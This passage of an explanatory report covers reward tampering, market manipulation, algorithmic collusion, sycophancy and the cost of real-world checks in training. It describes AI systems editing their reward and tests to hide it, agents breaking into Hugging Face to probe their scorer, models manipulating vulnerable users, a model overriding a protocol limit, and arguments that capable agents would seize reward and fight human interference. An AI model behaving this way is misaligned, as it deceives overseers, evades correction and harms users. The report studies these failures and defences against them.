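REALab is a simulated world in which researchers can study this problem. In one task, an agent collects apples, and a program records its reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the true reward is 3, so the program puts the other block at position 3. If the agent pushes that block to 8, it reads a reward of 8 until the program next updates the block's position. If it pushes the base block to −5 instead, the error is permanent, because the program keeps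 placing the other block relative to the base block's original position, and every later reward is 5 too high.

REALab is a simulation, so researchers can compare the reward the agent reads with the reward it earned. Outside a simulation, they would need a second measurement that the agent had not corrupted to make this comparison.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence against tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, separately chosen one. Suppose working deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering makes the next score 10, whichever action the agent asks about. Under ordinary training, the agent gets a score of 10 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper.

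Now suppose the agent tampers half the time and chooses its queries independently of its actions. Queries about working return 1 or 10 equally often, averaging 5.5, while queries about tampering return 0 or 10 equally often, averaging 5. Working still scores higher because the corruption raises both averages and can't favour the action that caused it.

This defence fails if the agent can corrupt the answers to some queries and not others. It also needs a supervisor who can judge an action that nobody has taken. It therefore suits human approval better than physical measurement, since a wind tunnel, for example, can only measure an object that has been built.

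Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent would look for ways to tamper with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

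Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance of being right. If it is right, covering the box gains 0.4 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4. If the hypothesis is wrong, the agent loses at most one step's reward of 0.6. The agent should therefore try the experiment if it plans more than about 150 steps ahead.

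Once the agent has learned that the camera determines its reward, it has an incentive to stop people from removing the paper. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a powerful enough agent would try to protect its reward from any interference, with catastrophic results.

Cohen and colleagues' argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, plans rationally under uncertainty, and has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. It also assumes that the experiment requires little sacrifice, and that the agent can take control of the reward and overcome people who try to stop it. They suggest that some designs might avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people and isolated agents that plan only a short way ahead.

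In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published shortly before the paper, the AI researcher Alex Turner disputes a more basic premise. He argues that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it but doesn't necessarily make the trained model want reward. On this view, a model that never tampers during training receives no reward for tampering and may never develop an interest in it. The disagreement is about whether training produces an agent that plans to maximise reward or a collection of habits that happened to earn it.

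An experiment in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) partly supports both sides. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, starting with flattery and progressing to editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never seen in training. The model edited its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Tampering spread to a new situation, as Turner's critics would expect, but it was very rare and appeared only after training had rewarded milder forms of gaming.

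METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

Whichever theory is right, a laboratory can keep the measurement out of the model's reach. It can put the force balance on a separate network, have it sign each reading cryptographically so that later changes are detectable, and give the model no way to send it commands. These steps protect a reading only after the instrument has produced it, so a thermometer that has been heated directly would still produce a wrong reading with a valid signature. Someone also has to maintain the instruments, and a model that can send messages might persuade that person to change a setting.

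### Moving prices

A trading model acts on the same market that supplies its score, so a developer can't put the whole measurement out of the model's reach. Suppose a model owns 10,000 shares of a rarely traded company, priced at $10 each, and its score values them at the day's last price. Just before the close, it buys another 500 shares at an average of $10.25, which pushes the price to $10.50. Its recorded profit is $5,125, nearly all of it from the shares it already had. If the price falls back to $10 the next morning, the model has lost $125.

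Trading firms have used computer programs to do this. In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Athena Capital Research had used an algorithm to place large orders in the last two seconds of trading and move the closing prices of thousands of stocks. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

People designed Athena's strategy, but a program can also discover manipulation on its own. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta ran an evolutionary program in a simulated market where its orders affected prices. He hadn't intended it to manipulate the market, but that was the best strategy it found. It couldn't have profited this way in an ordinary backtest, because past prices don't respond to new orders. As with the accidental radio, more realistic feedback made a new exploit possible.

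A developer can score the cash left after the model has sold everything, instead of the value of its shares at the last price. In the example, selling 10,500 shares would push the price back down and expose the false profit. But this does not stop a model from tricking other traders into paying too much, because the model then receives real money. The score is accurate in that case, so the developer needs a separate check on how the model made the money.

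Bettors in prediction markets can also try to change the event or the report that settles the bet. An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes, according to Insurance Journal. A model that only states probabilities has little opportunity to do this, but an agent that can send email has more, and a reward for accuracy gives it a reason to make its forecasts come true.

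### Learned collusion

Profits can also rise because competitors stop competing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, with profit as the only reward. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

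The measure is 0 under full competition and 1 when sellers act together as a monopoly. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Each program had learned that undercutting the other would not stay profitable for long.

These were very simple programs in an artificial market, and they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Language models seem to learn faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the instructions affected how high those prices were. Assad, Clark and colleagues found some evidence in a real market by studying German petrol stations that appeared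 to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found a similar effect among trading programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulations, some programs learned to trade cautiously because rivals retaliated when one traded aggressively. Others became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned, which led them to abandon profitable aggressive strategies after a few unlucky results. Both groups kept profits above the competitive level, so high profits alone can't show that the programs learned to trade well.

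The reward measured profit accurately in all these cases. But if the developer wanted a program that finds better prices or makes a market more efficient, the reward had a large proxy gap. A shop that wanted only profit might see no failure, even though its customers paid more.

Testing a pricing program against unfamiliar rivals can reveal collusion. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that collusion among simple pricing programs broke down when the programs faced rivals they had not trained with. But limiting the strategies available to the programs could make collusion survive. Many real competitors may use the same software or underlying language model, so unfamiliar rivals in a test could behave differently from those in the market.

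### Approval from users

Users' reactions to a chatbot are also a real-world signal, and a developer can collect millions of them at little cost. OpenAI used this signal in a GPT-4o update released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more flattering. The model endorsed users' doubts, anger and bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the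 other results.

Many of the ratings were probably sincere. A thumbs-up measures whether someone liked an answer, and people may like flattery even when it harms them. A larger trial would have measured this approval more precisely without detecting the problem.

A model can also change what its users approve of. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an automated assistant that encourages a user to depend on addictive games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. The ratings go up, but the assistant has done harm by the standards the user had at the start. It is hard to tell here whether the assistant is satisfying the measurement or tampering with it, because the user's judgment is part of the measurement.

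In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those who were easily influenced. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a random sample of conversations would mostly show normal behaviour. Using another language model to filter out manipulative conversations during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

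A developer could ask users a month later whether a chatbot's advice had worked. This would catch some answers that were pleasant to read but turned out badly. It would miss people who had stopped using the chatbot, and those who had followed flattering advice might still defend it. Some results don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether a recommended repair fixed the machine. But for advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no such result to check.

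## What does real-world checking cost, and how can it be rationed?

Users rate chatbots for free, but most real-world checks require time on expensive equipment. A developer who trains a model on the results of these checks has to pay for each one, wait for it to finish, and risk a bad attempt breaking something.

### A million verdicts

A training run with 1,000 steps, 64 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task needs 1,000 × 64 × 16 = 1,024,000 verdicts. A wind tunnel that tested ten designs an hour, day and night, would need 102,400 hours, or about 11.7 years, to produce them.

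Ten an hour is optimistic for a full-size car. A2 Wind Tunnel's *Motorsports Pricing & FAQ* lists a price of $595 an hour, and the tunnel typically completes four to six runs an hour. A run takes about five minutes and includes at least two readings, each averaged over 77 seconds. At those rates the million verdicts would cost $102–152 million, not including the cost of building the car bodies.

Other tunnels charge similar or higher prices. Embry-Riddle's *Wind Tunnel Facility* lists $600 an hour for companies and $230 for government users, sold in eight-hour days. Iowa State University's *ISU Icing Research Tunnel (ISU-IRT) Usage Rates for External Users* (2024) lists $8,000 a day, including an operator. The University of Washington's *KWT Rate Guide 2024* includes a charge of $4,600 a day for reserved time that a customer leaves idle. This matters for reinforcement learning because the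 tunnel would stand empty while the model updated and a workshop built the next batch.

Robots and laboratories can be faster. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a robot station that ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours and needed a person only three times. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports 180 attempts on a real robot in 202 minutes, including the time to put the objects back. For comparison, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that 1,000 simulated attempts took about 20 hours on eight cloud machines and cost about $300. The table assumes that everything runs without a break.

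| Check | Reported rate | Time for 1,024,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A2 Wind Tunnel | 4–6 runs an hour | 19–29 years |
| Protein laboratory of Smith and colleagues, last three rounds | 15,264 recipes in two months | 11 years |
| *AutoEval*, one robot station | about 850 attempts a day | 3.3 years |
| *RoboDojo*, real robot | 180 attempts in 202 minutes | 2.2 years |
| Household simulator, eight machines | 1,000 attempts in 20 hours | 2.3 years |

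The simulator looks no faster than the robots, but a developer can rent ten times as many machines and finish in about three months for the same total cost of about $307,000. Adding robot arms is harder, and adding ten wind tunnels is much harder. The people who look after the arms can also cost more than the hardware. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), one operator supervised three stations with low-cost arms and spent about ten seconds per attempt resetting the scene and scoring. At that rate, a million attempts would still take about 2,800 hours of operator time. *ScaleEvals* (2026) cut active human time from four hours to five minutes per 100 attempts.

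Some of this saving comes from replacing the human judge. *AutoEval* uses a trained classifier to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and *ScaleEvals* has an automatic grader whose scores people can inspect and correct. Although the attempts are physical, a model judges them, and a policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) could learn to fool that model.

### What noise adds to the bill

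One test of each design may not show which is better. Suppose repeated tests of one design have a standard deviation of σ, and the true difference between two designs is δ. After n tests of each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

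n ≈ 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Each design therefore needs about 16 tests if the noise equals the difference, and about 63 if the noise is twice as large.

In the protein laboratory, wells with the same recipe typically varied by 17%. Showing that one recipe yields 10% more than another would take about 46 wells of each. With four wells per recipe, the laboratory could reliably detect only differences of about 34% or more. The staff had already reduced the variation from more than 40%, which cut the number of wells needed for any comparison by a factor of at least 5.5, and improving the instrument in this way can save more money than choosing experiments more cleverly.

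Pass-or-fail results need even more repeats. Telling apart two robot policies with success rates of 60% and 50% takes about 385 attempts with each, or most of a day at *AutoEval*'s rate.

Training doesn't have to settle every comparison, because each update averages over many rollouts. Suppose a developer can afford N tests and runs k of them on each design. If the designs' true scores have a standard deviation of σ_d, the variance of the average score is

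(kσ_d² + σ²) ÷ N

For a fixed number of tests, the variance is smallest when each design is tested once. If the noise is twice the spread between designs, testing each design 16 times gives four times the variance of testing 16 times as many designs once each. As a rough rule, a developer should therefore use training tests on new designs and save repeats for choosing a final one, unless a design costs far more to build than to test.

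### Delay, credit and resets

More equipment lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it doesn't make each one faster. Each training step in the million-verdict budget produces 1,024 recipes, which would fit on 14 of the protein laboratory's plates. Even if robots ran all 14 at once, each plate would need 20 hours in the incubator, so 1,000 steps in a row would take 2.3 years. The developer could keep training on older results in the meantime, but those would describe recipes that the current model might no longer propose. In markets, it can take years to tell skill from luck. A developer can avoid the wait for forecasts by replaying questions that have already been settled, but can't look up the drag of a shape that nobody has built.

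A late result is also harder to learn from when many decisions led to it. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That one bit of information is spread across millions or billions of decisions, and it doesn't show which ones were bad.

To show how many trials learning can take, Gwern cites Andrej Karpathy's account of a program that learned to play the video game Pong. If the program wins 12 games out of 100, and each game has 200 decisions, training makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and all 17,600 from the lost games less likely, including the good ones. The errors average out over enough games, but the program needed about 200,000 games to become slightly better than its opponent. A wind tunnel could not supply 200,000 long trials. Crediting each decision for results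 over a shorter period can help, as it did in Avdiiv and colleagues' tunnel, where the controller settled after about 20 episodes.

Learning a model of the environment can help much more, because the program can then work out which action caused what. Gwern cites PILCO, a method that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, while standard methods could still struggle after 10,000. However, PILCO needs too much computation for much harder problems. A learned model is also a simulator, so a program that plans with it can exploit the model's errors.

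Group comparison, the method described at the start of the report, also requires all 16 rollouts on a task to begin from the same conditions. A laboratory can fill 16 fresh wells, but a robot that knocks over a cup changes the scene for the next attempt. *AutoEval* trained a second policy to restore the scene. If that policy tends to leave the cup closer to the robot after certain kinds of attempt, the next attempt starts with an unfair advantage. *ScaleEvals* avoids resets by generating a new task after each attempt, but different policies can then face different tasks, and the comparison has to account for this.

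### Damage while the model explores

A model learns by trying things that may not work. A failed attempt in a simulator wastes some computing time, but Wan and colleagues point out that a single wrong action can damage a real robot. A check made after the attempt is too late to prevent that damage.

One solution is a safety layer, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Wan and colleagues describe work by Thumm and Althoff, who trained a simulated robot arm to work next to a person, using recordings of human movement. The layer allowed an action only if the arm could still stop completely before the person could come within its range, and otherwise stopped the arm. Because fewer episodes ended early in dangerous collisions, the arm also learned a better policy.

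Such safety layers have to be cautious, so they reject some actions that would have been safe, and the model gets no feedback on them. They also rely on assumptions about how fast a person can move and how far the robot's arm can reach. If the calculation leaves out a long tool the robot is holding, an action that passes the check can still hit someone.

A person can act as the safety layer instead. In HIL-SERL, another system that Wan and colleagues cover, an operator took over when a robot was about to make a mistake, and the robot learned from those corrections. Within a few hours, it succeeded almost every time at precise tasks. This works when one person watches one robot, but it is expensive for the thousands of attempts that a language model might need.

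The agent also must not be able to turn off the check. Gwern recounts how Paul Brand, a doctor who treated leprosy, spent years developing gloves and socks that warned patients with no sense of pain when they were injuring themselves. The patients ignored the warnings. When Brand's team added electric shocks, patients turned the system off before doing something dangerous, then turned it back on.

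### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A developer can run most checks in a simulator and use a few real ones to correct the estimate. SureSim, a method described in Wan and colleagues' survey, does this for robot policies. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated attempts. The developer repeats 100 of those attempts on a real robot. The policy succeeds in 60 of them, compared with 72 of the same 100 in simulation. SureSim then lowers the overall estimate by the 12-point difference, to 58%.

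The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing between saved versions of a robot policy, describes a related technique called control variates. With plenty of simulated runs, it reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the trials, and 0.9 saves 81%.

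This gives a better estimate of one policy's performance, but subtracting 12 points from every score doesn't affect training, because a constant shift cancels out of the advantage. The model still learns to exploit the same errors. To change what the model learns, the correction has to differ between designs, for example with one correction for ridged bodies and another for smooth ones.

The protein campaign shows that a correction can be right on average and still rank mixtures wrongly. Its six best mixtures yielded an average of 0.52 grams per litre in small wells and 2.92 in tubes, so a developer might multiply every small-well reading by 5.6 to predict the tube yield. This would predict 4.35 grams per litre for the mixture with the highest small-well yield, which actually made 2.77 in tubes. It would predict 1.62 for the mixture with the lowest small-well yield, which made 3.04, the most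 of the six. These readings are few and noisy, however.

A correction also becomes outdated. SureSim was tested on a policy that did not change, but Wan and colleagues argue that a retrained policy will meet different situations, so the difference has to be measured again.

### Testing only what a cheap check passes

Another option is to send only promising candidates to the real test. Suppose 1% of a model's designs are good, and a simulator passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, it passes 9 good ones and 99 bad ones. That leaves 108 real tests to run instead of 1,000, and one in 12 finds a good design instead of one in 100.

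If the simulator wrongly rejects a good design, nobody will find out, because the design never gets a physical test. If it wrongly rejects a whole family of shapes, the model will receive no reward for any of them. A filter based on known successes can be especially restrictive. *RACE* ranks robot policies without running them, using recordings of successful attempts, so a policy that succeeds in an unfamiliar way might not make the shortlist.

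A filter also becomes a target for training. If a rejected design gets no reward, the easiest way for the model to improve early on is to learn what the filter accepts. A bad design that passes the filter still fails in the tunnel, which limits the damage, but each one uses up a tunnel run.

Even a simple filter can miss a faulty design. The program that checked GPT-5's recipes required 2 microlitres of a base mixture in each well. In one plate, GPT-5 tried to override that volume to make room for other ingredients. The design passed the check, and the wells ended up with more than the permitted 20 microlitres. Smith and colleagues found the flaw after the robots had run the plate, then added a rule against it.

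### Paying for the informative measurement

A measurement is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Suppose a developer must choose between two designs, and a predictor estimates the difference between them with a known uncertainty. If the predicted difference is zero, a perfect measurement improves the expected result by 0.40 times the uncertainty. If the predicted difference is twice the uncertainty, the improvement is only 0.0085 times the uncertainty, so measuring is worth 47 times as much in the first case. CAMEO, the materials search described earlier, used this principle to find its best composition after measuring 19 of 177 samples.

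A developer can use the same idea to decide when to stop. If one robot policy wins nearly all of its first trials against another, there is little reason to finish a planned set of 385. But stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces false alarms. Someone who checks at ten evenly spaced points, using the ordinary 5% threshold each time, will declare a difference between two equal policies about 19% of the time. *RACE* cites sequential tests that account for early stopping by setting a stricter threshold.

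These methods rely on the predictor's estimate of its own uncertainty. If that estimate is low but the predictor is wrong about ridged bodies, the methods will never select the measurements that would correct the error. Training makes such errors more likely to matter because it favours designs that the predictor rates highly. A developer can guard against this by measuring some designs at random, including ones with low estimated uncertainty.

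### Learning to predict the result

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced nearly all of their expensive checks with predictions. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Checking a proposal means training a language model with the change and measuring how well it predicts text. This check runs on computers, but like a laboratory check, it is expensive because each one requires a complete experiment.

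One such experiment could take about 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Lin and colleagues estimate that a modest training run, with 25,600 proposals, would use 1.15 million processor-hours and cost over $16 million. So they gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 real experiments in its prompt and had it predict each result instead. They used the predicted improvement as the reward for training Qwen3.8-27B.

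At three points during training, the researchers tested the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest in real experiments and added the results to its records. By the end, they had run 200 real experiments and used predictions to score about 24,600 proposals.

Lin and colleagues measured how often the predictor put two proposals in the right order. Without these updates, using only the original 100 records, its accuracy fell from 0.72 early in training to 0.37 by step 128, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the updates, accuracy was still 0.61.

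One proposed change to a training method shows how this happened. The predictor predicted that it would help, with scores between +0.7 and +1.25, but the real result was −1.46. In the run without updates, the share of proposals using the change rose from 30% to 79% for that family of models. In the other run, the first update included the real result, and the share fell to 8%.

The choice of experiments mattered as much as the number. Every version below except the first used 200 real experiments. The scores are the average improvement, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, on tasks kept out of training.

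| Records given to the predictor | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| 300 records in the prompt of the untrained Qwen model, no predictor | 4.04 |
| 100 original records, plus 100 chosen at random before training | 14.76 |
| 100 original records, plus random proposals from the model during training | 10.84 |
| 100 original records, plus the top-rated proposals during training | 17.06 |

Measuring the top-rated proposals works well because their predicted scores are the most likely to be too high, as with the best of 1,000 simulated designs, and because training is about to reinforce those proposals.

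The trained model's average improvement was higher than that of GPT-6 Sol, which averaged only 6.15 when it proposed changes itself with 300 records in its prompt. But when Lin and colleagues compared the two models' averages on each starting point, the trained model did better just 51.7% of the time. Its lead seems to come from a few large successes, and 39.2% of its proposals still made the target model worse.

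The predictor also remained exploitable between updates. At step 96, 32 steps after the third update, it still overestimated results by 0.85 on the researchers' scale. A fourth update reduced the overestimate to 0.17. A developer using this method in a laboratory would have to keep taking measurements throughout training.

### Keeping real tests as an audit

Instead of using scarce real tests in training, a developer can train on a cheap verifier and use the real tests to find out whether the improvement is genuine. Wan and colleagues propose a way to measure this. The developer scores the first and last versions of a policy with the verifier used in training, then scores both again with a panel of verifiers that played no part in it, and calculates

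share of the gain that transfers = gain on the panel ÷ gain on the training verifier

If a policy's success rate rises from 40% to 90% according to the training verifier but only from 40% to 60% according to the panel, 0.4 of the gain transfers. A negative ratio means that the policy got worse by the panel's standard while its reward rose. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains, because the ratio is unreliable when the training gain is small. They say nobody has yet measured how far a robot policy's reward diverges from its real performance during training, although the simulators needed to do it are available.

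A panel of language models could miss the same flaws as the training verifier, especially if the models were trained on similar data. Physical tests are more independent, and an audit needs far fewer of them than training does. Suppose a developer picks 300 designs at random from those the training verifier accepted, and all 300 pass in the wind tunnel. If 1% of accepted designs were bad, all 300 would pass only about 5% of the time. The audit would take 50–75 hours at A2's usual pace and cost $30,000–45,000, plus the cost of building the designs.

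The result applies only to the model that produced those designs. Wan and colleagues make the same point about statistical guarantees for robot verifiers. Such a guarantee assumes that future attempts resemble the ones used to calibrate it, and further training breaks this assumption.

An audit also stops being independent when a developer uses its results to make choices, just as held-back prices do when they are used to choose a strategy in a backtest. If 20 saved versions of a policy all succeed half the time and each gets 100 real trials, the best will appear to succeed about 59% of the time. A second set of tests, used only once at the end, would give an unbiased estimate.

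### A slow check on a fast one

Gwern thinks a slow check can usefully influence training, as long as it operates at a different level. The essay argues that many systems learn in two layers. A fast inner process learns from frequent but possibly misleading signals, while a slow outer process selects on what finally matters. In a company, for example, managers plan with internal measures such as daily users, and bankruptcy eventually removes companies whose measures no longer track profit.

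DeepMind used this structure in 2018 to train agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. Each agent learned from the points it earned during a match. These were plentiful but imperfect, since an agent could collect points while its team lost. An outer process compared 30 agents by whether they won, then replaced weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. Some alterations changed how much reward an agent gave itself for each kind of point.

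A developer could train several copies of a design model on differently adjusted simulators, then test a few designs from each copy in a wind tunnel every month. The developer would continue training the copy with the best measured results, using its simulator settings. Choosing one copy out of 30 provides at most about 5 bits of information, which is too little to teach a model how to shape a body but can reveal which simulator's errors are producing poor designs.

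The outer check works only if it happens often enough and successful systems can be copied. Gwern notes that companies don't meet the second condition, because a new division rarely inherits whatever made its parent successful. This may explain why companies don't steadily improve as species or computer programs do. Trained models can be copied exactly, so selection should work better on them.

Gwern's claim that the outer signal is "uncheatable" is too strong. Gwern also writes that large companies can survive on inertia or by capturing their regulators, and that a decline can last for decades. Selection in a wind tunnel would likewise favour any copy whose designs exploited the mounting strut. With only a few tests a month, this would happen more slowly than if every rollout were tested, and the developer would have more time to notice.
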